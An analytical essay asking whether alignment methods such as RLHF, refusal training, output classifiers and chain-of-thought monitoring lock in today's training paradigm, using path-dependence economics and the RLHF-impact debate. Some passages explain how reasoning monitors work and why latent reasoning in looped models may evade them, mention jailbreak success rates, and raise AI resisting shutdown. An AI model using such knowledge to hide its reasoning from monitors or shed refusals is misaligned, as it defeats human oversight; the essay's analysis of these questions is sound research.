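# Do today's alignment techniques entrench the training paradigm they were built for?

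## The current way of training AI models and the safety methods built for it

Most of the AI systems that people now use for writing, programming and research are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build them in much the same way. They pretrain a large transformer, the standard network design for such models, on text and other data. They then tune it with examples, feedback and reinforcement learning, and release it with weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that mostly stay fixed. This recipe is the current paradigm. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and most alignment methods in daily use were developed around this recipe. Those methods are now supported by money, skill and rules. It is an open question whether that investment also entrenches the recipe or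 delays a successor, meaning a design or learning method that would replace all or part of it.

The answer matters because different designs fail in different ways. A system that keeps learning from its users may drift after the company tests it, while a model whose weights are frozen after testing carries different risks. If safety work fixes the design of AI, it also fixes which of these risks people live with. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a reason to keep other training methods available. Nobody yet knows whether, or when, current training will produce systems that resist shutdown, but if it does, developers would gain a lot from having another method ready that makes such resistance less likely. Still, whether entrenchment is bad depends on which alternatives it keeps out. Present models write much of their reasoning in words, and a successor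 might not, so people could lose a way to see how a model reasons if developers left the current paradigm.

### From raw text to a released model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. Developers repeat this over a large part of the public internet. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version named George W. Bush, then went on to produce text about the governor of Florida and an executive order, along with scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by tuning Llama, gave the name and the dates of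 the two terms, then stopped.

Supervised tuning begins that conversion. Developers show the model questions with good answers and train it on the same next-token objective, usually computing the loss only on the answer's tokens. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became standard, used roughly 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, most of them synthetic. Feedback training follows, in which people or other models judge whole answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

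The newest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A program checks whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that the method reshapes attempts a model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. It therefore depends heavily on pretraining. It also used little compute at first. For DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that popularised the method, Lambert counts 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for pretraining the base model, or about 5% of the total, though the share at leading developers has grown quickly since. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference tuning entirely for tasks with checkable answers. The stage that most people associate with alignment is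 therefore already optional in part of the pipeline, which is a reason not to treat the paradigm as indivisible.

The order is less strict in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production training as a loop in which teams keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models. The recipe still produces frontier models. In its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to bets across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

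Eventually the loop stops and the developer releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a typical release. Anthropic took snapshots of the model during training and, unless it noted otherwise, ran the published tests on the final ones. It then released one set of weights in two forms: Fable 5 for the public, with extra classifiers that block dangerous uses, and Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. People can learn about the product from tests on a frozen snapshot only because the product has the same weights.

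### How RLHF works

Most people can pick the more tactful of two answers, even though nobody can write down a formula for tact. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these choices into a training signal.

The supervised model first writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them or choose between pairs. Anthropic, for example, uses crowd workers from data-work platforms to make these choices. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The difference between two answers' scores usually represents the log-odds that a person would prefer the first, so a difference of 0 means even odds and a difference of 2 means odds of about seven to one. The supervised model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm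 adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The weak point is the reward model, which only approximates human judgement. If training pushes too hard on its score, the model ends up with answers that score well and that people would not in fact like. Developers therefore charge a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

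$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer; x is a prompt from the collection 𝒟; y is an answer that π generates; r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it; and 𝔼 means the average. The starting model is π_ref, which developers keep frozen for comparison. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities under π have moved from those under π_ref, and it is zero when the two agree. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalized, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref. The penalty for a single answer is β times the natural logarithm of its probability under π divided by its probability under π_ref. An answer that is ten times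 as probable under π as under π_ref therefore loses about 2.3β from its score.

The formula requires answers that a judge can compare, weights that training can adjust, and a probability for each answer before and after tuning, but it does not specify a transformer. It also presupposes a starting model worth staying close to, which in practice comes from pretraining. The method fit the current paradigm closely from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reported that OpenAI's new models had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in the tuning on human data. OpenAI could therefore add the method without changing the existing design. Dung and Mai similarly attribute the method's spread to the fact that it can be added on top of other tuning at moderate cost and makes models more usable as well as safer.

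Human judges matter less in alignment training now than they did in 2022. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes two kinds of alignment training in practical use. In one, a grader, usually another AI, scores the model's actions against a written specification or "constitution" during reinforcement learning. In the other, developers work on what the model absorbs in pretraining, either by writing datasets for the purpose or by steering the model towards the well-behaved parts of its pretraining data. Pachocki finds the grading approach brittle in situations that training did not cover, and the pretraining approach weak under heavy optimisation for hard goals. Both approaches rely on pretraining followed by later tuning.

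### Refusals, filters and written reasoning

Refusal training tunes a model to decline certain requests. It uses the methods just described, with examples and graders that favour refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. Doing both is hard, and a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. These behaviours are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who can tune the weights further can also train the refusals away. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), a sceptical essay, argues more generally that alignment is opt-in and that other developers can skip it or undo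 it. Refusal training therefore needs weights that can be trained before release and that stay unchanged afterwards.

An output filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested such filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied on its harmlessness training alone, 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded, compared with less than 5% when classifiers checked its inputs and outputs. The classifiers caused slightly more false alarms and required a moderate amount of extra computing.

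The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates each output in the context of the conversation, which makes disguised answers easier to catch. It runs its more computationally demanding check only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. It also adds probes that read the model's internal activations. Unlike a text filter, which can work on text from any source, a probe depends on the internals of the particular network developers trained it for.

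Reading the chain of thought is the safety method most closely tied to how present models work. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps as text before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads those steps and flags suspicious cases, so the developer can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely. This can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

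Pachocki explains that chain-of-thought monitoring works because training rewards the outcome of a model's reasoning and does not grade the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. The architecture also helps, because an ordinary transformer has to pass a sufficiently complicated computation through written tokens, as described in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The method therefore depends on models reasoning in words and on developers not grading those words.

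Monitorability, or how well an observer can judge a model's behaviour from what is visible, is already declining under the current paradigm. OpenAI found it lower in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic found Mythos 5's reasoning text denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Pachocki names better pretraining as one cause, because it lets models do more without any written reasoning. Monitoring written reasoning could therefore stop working even if developers keep the current design.

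### Three sizes of change

"A new paradigm" can mean changes of very different size, and the entrenchment question has a different answer for each.

A new tuning algorithm is the smallest change to the training paradigm. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal as RLHF but trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. Lambert recounts that the DPO paper came out in May 2023 but that no influential model used the method until the autumn, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Open-model developers then widely adopted it. DPO left the network, the pretraining and the release process unchanged, so it hardly counts as a successor to the current paradigm.

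A new architecture can change how the network computes while leaving much of the training pipeline unchanged. Text diffusion models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. Looped transformers run some of their layers several times before producing a token, which gives more computation from the same weights. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis from September 2026, lists several looped models: Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops; Ouro used four; and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion, uses two. Each extra loop allows more latent reasoning, which happens in internal vectors and can't be read as text. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but more of its reasoning may happen between written tokens.

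The largest change would be a new way of learning. Under continual learning, a system would keep learning from experience after release, which would break the assumption that its weights are fixed. World models learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. Other researchers want systems with formal safety guarantees. Scientist AI, a proposal that Dung and Mai examine, belongs with these safety-by-design efforts. It would pursue no goals of its own. One component would form theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions with explicit uncertainty. Developers would train both from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a reasoner ought to hold after weighing the evidence. The system would still consist of neural networks, but developers would drop the sequence of pretraining, supervised tuning and RLHF. Dung and Mai think it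 might still be possible to combine Scientist AI with that sequence, but that only substantial experiments could show whether it is.

Scientist AI and debate both came out of safety research, but both fit today's training pipeline poorly, which complicates the claim that safety research entrenches that pipeline. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, fits poorly because it assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. RLHF and the interpretability methods, which work on a network's internals, combine with the pipeline easily.

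### Prevention, delay and steering

People who worry that alignment work entrenches the current paradigm may have any of three claims in mind, and they often run them together.

- Safety methods prevent a successor. A better design is available, and developers never adopt it because they cannot make it safe, or show that it is safe, by the means they know. This is the boldest claim and the hardest to support, since a design that never appears leaves little evidence behind.
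- Safety methods delay a successor. There should then be a gap between the time a design works and the time developers deploy it, and safety work should account for part of the gap. The slow months of DPO would not count, because the obstacle was a training setting.
- Safety methods change which successor comes. Developers move on, but they choose the variant that their existing monitors and tests can handle.

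Astra is a possible case of steering. In September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built the model with looped layers. According to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI changed the architecture only as far as a safety method allowed.

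This account is OpenAI's own, however, and the same analysis suggests that a small number of loops may simply be the efficient choice at present. If so, OpenAI might have stopped at much the same depth even without a monitor to protect. The three claims also overlap over time. Kahn reports that one critic, a former OpenAI governance researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A standard that capped the depth of unreadable computation would steer developers towards shallow loops. It would also delay deeply looped models, or prevent them for as long as it stayed in force.

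## How a technology becomes locked in

Claims that safety work prevents, delays or steers a successor draw on an older idea in economics called path dependence. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present merits, so a technology can stay in use even if it is not the best one available. For example, the rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's railway routes. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces this width to the engineer George Stephenson, who knew it from the coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for his modern railways. Engineers have usually preferred a broader track, but new lines had to connect to old ones, so their builders copied the existing width.

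Path dependence can turn into lock-in, where users stay with a technology because switching to an alternative would cost more than they would gain. Spain's railway track, for example, has a different width from France's, and the estimated $5 billion cost of converting it has kept it that way.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The best-known account of how lock-in happens is a small mathematical model in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the basic version, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and each permanently chooses one of two technologies, A or B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adoption makes the chosen technology more valuable to later adopters, perhaps because engineers learn from its use. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and people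 consider only what each is worth when they choose.

Take someone who prefers B. Let b be the value of B to this person before anyone has adopted it, and a the lower value of A. Let s be the value that each earlier adoption adds, and n_A and n_B the numbers who have adopted each technology so far. This person takes A anyway when

$$a + s\,n_A > b + s\,n_B, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}.$$

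The left side of the second inequality is A's lead, and the right side is the person's preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. Suppose B starts out worth 10 to this person and A worth 6, a gap of 4, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The person will then choose A only if its lead is more than 8. If 20 people have adopted A and 12 have adopted B, both are worth 16 and the person is indifferent. With one more adopter, A is worth 16.5, and even people who prefer B choose A. Each choice of A lengthens its lead, so nobody picks B again. In Arthur's own illustration, the gap is 2 and the gain 0.1, so the lead must exceed 20.

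Before that point, A's lead rises by one when someone who prefers A arrives and falls by one when someone who prefers B does, with each as likely as the two sides of a coin. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical exposition, describes this as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, from which the lead cannot return. In the example, if the preferences are mirror images of each other, the barriers stand at a lead of 9 for either technology. Lock-in could be avoided only if arrivals stayed balanced for ever, which has probability zero. A run of 17 arrivals who all prefer A would carry the lead to A's barrier from anywhere in between, and although any particular 17 arrivals have only about a 1 in 131,000 chance of being such a run, one will occur eventually if people keep arriving. The lead usually reaches a barrier much sooner, after 81 arrivals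 on average if indifferent people stick with their old favourite.

The model predicts that one technology will win, but not which one, because that depends heavily on early luck. In the example, a lead of three adopters gives A a two in three chance of taking the whole market, even though half of all eventual adopters prefer B.

Lock-in depends on adoption continuing to bring gains. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, Arthur (1983) shows that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of experience run out and the value of each levels off. If adoption adds nothing, the market tends towards an even split. So someone who claims lock-in must show both that a technology got ahead early and that being ahead still makes it better or cheaper than its rivals.

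The basic version also doesn't show that the outcome leaves anyone worse off, since some people prefer A and others prefer B. Arthur therefore added a version in which everyone has the same preferences. A's value starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone after. After ninety adoptions, A is worth 19 to the next person, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it instead.

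Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this requires adopters who know what each technology is worth today but nothing about how that will change. If they knew that B would overtake A, they would have reason to coordinate on B, or to wait. And if a company owned B, it could subsidise the first adopters and earn the money back later. This is a strong objection in the case of AI, where a few wealthy companies own the leading models and can afford years of losses on a design they believe in, though they would have to pick the right design. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor for new and unproven technologies. It is poor here too, since nobody can yet say how fast each possible successor would improve with use.

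### QWERTY and its critics

Much of the debate about lock-in has been about the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traces the keyboard's layout to a mechanical fault in Christopher Sholes's early typewriter. The metal bars that carried the letters jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and mechanics at Remington, the arms maker that bought the manufacturing rights, completed the QWERTY layout in 1873. It spread slowly at first, and at the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon made machines without the jamming bars, and some of them used a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

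In David's account, touch typing decided which keyboard layout became standard. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the start. A typist's training was useful only on a matching machine, so employers bought machines that suited the available typists, and typists learned the layout that employers had. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keys had become cheap, so makers adapted their machines to the typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though the jamming problem was going away.

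David went on to call QWERTY the wrong system. His evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with the Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak had designed in the 1930s to be faster. The Navy reported that within ten days, the gain in speed had repaid the cost of retraining typists.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than the Dvorak keyboard. In a Navy experiment they describe in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), 14 typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. However, the Navy measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned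 the patent on his keyboard, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

A more careful test came in the 1950s, when the General Services Administration, a US government agency, was considering changing keyboards. Ten typists practised on Dvorak for four hours a day and took well over 25 days to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists practising on QWERTY. The study concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

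This refutes the ten-day claim but not all of David's argument. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis showed that other keyboards competed, and even won typing contests, but not who taught people to type on them. If most teachers taught only QWERTY, then history did determine which layout won. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomist Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, but accepts that switching would not be worth the cost. *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011) found that the layout was close to the best solution its designers could have reached in 1873 to a problem that turned out to be temporary. QWERTY is therefore a fair example of path dependence, though not a good example of a market stuck with a bad product.

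### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis think that people often establish a weak form of path dependence and then draw conclusions that need a strong one. They distinguish three degrees:

- First-degree path dependence does no harm. An early choice ties people to one option, but that option is as good as any other.
- In second-degree path dependence the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when they made it. People may regret it, and it may be expensive to undo, but they did the best they could with what they knew.
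- Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error. People knew, or could have known, that another option was better even after counting the cost of reaching it, there was a workable way to get there, and they still did not take it.

Only the third degree involves a failure that someone could have remedied, and some writers reserve the word lock-in for it. FindLaw's encyclopedia entry, for instance, applies the term only where better alternatives exist, people know about them and the cost of switching is not high. A company that keeps its present AI models because replacing them would be too expensive is locked in under the broader definition but not under this one, and keeping them may be the right decision.

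So AI developers' continued use of pretrained transformers proves very little about lock-in. It would be a third-degree case only if someone could identify a successor with known or knowable advantages that exceeded the full cost of switching. Nobody could have shown this for a design that existed only as a proposal.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, thinks this test is too easy on markets. He calls it circular to argue that if a better option existed, some firm would have found it profitable to switch. What is profitable for one firm, given what the others are doing, can differ from what would be best for all of them together. He also asks why those who suspect a loss should have to measure it when those who believe the market is near its best outcome do not have to measure anything. The experimental evidence favours the other side. Jane Takes On History's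 *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that when Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had people choose between competing products in laboratory experiments in 2009, they found no case in which an inferior product kept the market. But a laboratory cannot easily reproduce ten years of accumulated skill and equipment, which David thought had kept QWERTY in place.

### Sunk costs and switching costs

Suppose a developer has spent $1 billion on safety tools for its present models. That money is a sunk cost. It is gone whether the developer keeps the models or replaces them, so it should not affect the decision, although people do sometimes keep spending on a bad option because of what they have already spent.

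The tools themselves, however, still work and cost little to keep using. Liebowitz and Margolis describe the general rule that a firm sensibly keeps old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment. An old machine can therefore stay in use after a better one is invented without anyone having made a mistake.

Switching costs are what a firm must still spend to change technologies, and they properly count against the change. If a new design needs new safety tools, the cost of building them is a switching cost. Whether the old tools cost $1 million or $10 billion makes no difference to the decision if the new ones would cost the same either way.

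An example with invented numbers shows how much rebuilding safety tools might delay a switch to a new paradigm. Suppose the total value a developer would gain by switching starts at zero and grows by $2 billion a year. New hardware, software and training cost $10 billion, and rebuilding the safety tools costs another $1 billion. The developer switches as soon as the gain covers the cost. Without the cost of rebuilding the safety tools, it would switch in year 5, when the gain reaches $10 billion. With that cost, the gain must reach $11 billion, which delays the switch by six months, to year 5.5.

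The delay equals the cost of rebuilding the safety tools divided by the yearly growth in the successor's advantage, so the same cost causes a longer delay when the successor improves slowly. If its advantage grew by only $0.5 billion a year, the extra $1 billion would push the switch from year 20 to year 22. If the advantage stopped growing at $10.5 billion, the same cost would prevent the switch. If a second, equally good successor could use the existing safety tools, the developer would switch to that one in year 5, and safety work would have affected which successor it chose without delaying the switch. The same safety work can therefore prevent a switch, delay it or change which successor is chosen, depending on how good the alternatives are.

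### Five ways that safety methods could entrench a paradigm

Safety methods could entrench the current paradigm in at least five ways, including through rebuilding costs. Each would leave different evidence.

Safety methods may make the current paradigm more valuable. For example, RLHF made models easier to use, which brings in customers whose money pays for further work on the same kind of model. In Arthur's model, anything that raises the value of only one technology reduces the lead it needs for lock-in. But if a safety method would be just as useful on a successor, it raises the value of both and gives the incumbent no advantage. Sales growth after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that it entrenched the paradigm. A better test would be to measure how much the same method adds to a current model and to a rival design, and then see whether customers or investors chose the current model because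 of the difference.

In the invented example, lock-in comes from the need to rebuild safety tools. Evidence for this would come from the bills and work records of a developer that actually changed designs, which would show which tools carried over, which ones engineers had to replace, and whether replacing them delayed the new model. If the engineers rebuilt the tools while other work on the model was still going on, the rebuilding may have cost money without causing a delay. Skills matter as well as software. Typewriter makers could change their keys more easily than typists could change their habits, and a safety team may likewise find it easier to get new code than to learn a new way of understanding models.

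Safety methods can also act as a condition of release. A developer may have a working successor and the money to make it safe, but no accepted way to show that it is safe. More spending would not allow the developer to release the model until someone invented a suitable test. The clearest evidence of this would be a finished model that outperformed the existing one, but that its developer held back or redesigned because a safety check made for the old design did not work on it. Documents from before the decision would be stronger evidence than later explanations, since a company can easily describe a choice it made for efficiency as one it made for safety. For example, OpenAI could have chosen the shallow looping in Astra for either reason.

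Money and attention that go into making present models safe are not available for other designs. Arthur noted that people in his model choose the best option available, and that no market pays them to explore a promising but undeveloped technology. In his 1983 paper, he suggested that a central authority could pay for that exploration as one possible remedy. But a large safety budget for present models does not by itself show that other designs received less, because the money might otherwise have gone into making the same models more capable. One would need to know what the funders and researchers would otherwise have done. Rejected proposals could help to show this, as could the research topics that people dropped when a large grant programme for present models opened.

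Finally, governments may write today's safety methods into rules. British railways show how this can go wrong. Until the middle of the twentieth century, they carried coal in small, outdated wagons, many of which belonged to the mines. Regulators had protected wagon owners from mistreatment by the railways, a reasonable aim in the nineteenth century, but this meant a railway had to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Puffert reports one historian's estimate that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. The small wagons stayed until the government nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Another historian has defended them as convenient for small deliveries, but they are still a stronger example of lock-in than QWERTY, because they were quickly replaced once the rules and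 the ownership changed.

To judge whether a rule locks in current AI models, one would first check its wording. A law requiring a particular test that only present models can pass would restrict developers to those models, whereas a law setting a maximum level of risk would let them meet it with any design. Even the restrictive law might have no effect if nobody wanted to build anything else. Stronger evidence of an effect would be a developer that dropped a design when the rule arrived and took it up again after the rule changed, or one that released the design only in countries without the rule.

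## The view that alignment work strengthened the current paradigm

People who think alignment work strengthened the current paradigm usually point to RLHF. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that alignment researchers did much of the work that turned large language models into usable products, which then drew many billions of dollars into the field. Ngo was at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw part of this history himself. For the rest, he relies on former colleagues and two books about the companies.

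He concludes that the researchers meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but were too quick to trust one another's reasons for building stronger models. He doesn't claim to know whether faster progress was bad for the world, because that would require reliable judgements about what would have happened otherwise. He also doesn't claim that anyone locked in the current paradigm. Someone making that claim would still start from his history, since it is the most detailed account of safety researchers making one kind of AI more valuable.

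### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, whom TIME describes as one of RLHF's principal architects, worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He and several colleagues saw RLHF as a step towards scalable oversight proposals such as debate, which aim to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. According to Ngo, the engineering soon diverged from these plans. Researchers first used RLHF to teach simple behaviours in toy environments, then applied it to language models in a series of papers that led to InstructGPT. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person interested only in capabilities would have done little in those papers differently.

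Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models, first to GPT-2 and then to GPT-3. One of his arguments was that alignment research needed models strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside the company, while Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, supported it.

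WebGPT, a 2021 project, let GPT models browse the internet. John Schulman, who worked on it, justified it on safety grounds, saying that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Ngo recalls that this persuaded several researchers who cared mainly about alignment to join. As he understands it, ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. Someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". The question-and-answer format and the RLHF tuning were already there, and OpenAI left out the browsing, which was unreliable.

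OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Ngo counts the launch among the events that did most to speed up AI. He sees the same mixing of aims at Anthropic, whose first paper, *A general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment*, presented building an assistant as a direct way to work on alignment. Anthropic built its own because no capable general assistant existed yet.

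Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with much of this view. He wrote in September 2026 that RLHF was key to training early AI assistants, and that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general AI progress. RLHF was an alignment method that made the product better. In his other example, chain-of-thought monitoring, an advance in capability made a safety method possible.

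*The Artificiality of Alignment*, a critical essay in The Gradient, attributes the overlap to commercial incentives. It argues that companies with products to sell will favour alignment research that improves those products, and that RLHF is "almost exactly tailored" to this purpose. It compares RLHF to the focus groups that marketers have long used. If this is right, RLHF was adopted because of commercial pressure at least as much as it attracted money, and a company with no alignment researchers might have developed something similar. That would weaken the claim that alignment work was what strengthened the paradigm.

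### What the InstructGPT experiment measured

The best evidence on how much RLHF improved language models comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI's alignment team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote the sample answers and ranked outputs in sets of four to nine. To test the results, contractors compared different models' outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

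Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to the largest GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

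Ngo reports a concern from the researcher Beth Barnes that such results make InstructGPT look better than it is, because the judges were the people whose preferences it was trained on. OpenAI checked for this with a separate group of contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original judges.

The gains were mostly in usefulness. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it produced more toxic text when users asked for it. During training, the team had prioritized helpfulness to the user and left the question of when a model should refuse for later work. RLHF on the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The team concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was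 then more cost-effective than training a larger model. This is close to the evidence needed to support Ngo's argument, because it shows that alignment researchers in 2022 were themselves recommending their work as an inexpensive way to make existing language models more valuable.

However, Ngo gets one important comparison wrong. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and the discussion below it, Christiano (2023) argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had used only supervised training on good dialogues. Ngo answers by quoting OpenAI's statement that labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and he adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised tuning. In fact, OpenAI's statement refers to GPT-3 as it came out of pretraining. The chart Ngo cites does include a supervised 175-billion-parameter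 model, but only as the baseline to which labellers compared each of the other models. Because InstructGPT had been through both supervised tuning and RLHF, its advantage over the pretrained GPT-3 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised 175-billion-parameter model about 73% of the time, so RLHF did add something that OpenAI's supervised training had not achieved. This is a much weaker result than a small model beating a supervised one 100 times its size would have been. It also doesn't prove Christiano wrong, because the supervised model learned from a small set of written answers, and a company without RLHF could have paid for many more. The preference rate also doesn't measure how many people would have signed up for a chatbot that gave slightly worse answers.

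### The dispute between Christiano and Habryka

Christiano defends his research on RLHF as groundwork for more ambitious methods such as debate, which also have to learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical, so he argues that someone had to show that RLHF, the simple version, worked. He accepts that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, but thinks the effect on progress was small, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. In a footnote he added later, he guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

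Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments under Christiano's essay. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also doubted that others would soon have used it, because more than a year after GPT-3, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF training was Anthropic, where many of the staff had come from OpenAI. When Christiano suggested that Schulman's team would have built something equally good, Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too and might have stayed away if someone had warned him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, did as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and he credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

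Christiano gave more weight to how OpenAI presented the model. ChatGPT was easy to use and let the public talk to it directly, and most of them hadn't noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought they would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than their tone suggests, since both thought ChatGPT's release sped up powerful AI by weeks rather than years. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought this money went more directly into pursuing general AI than most investment does. These are informed guesses, with no data behind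 the conversion from dollars to weeks.

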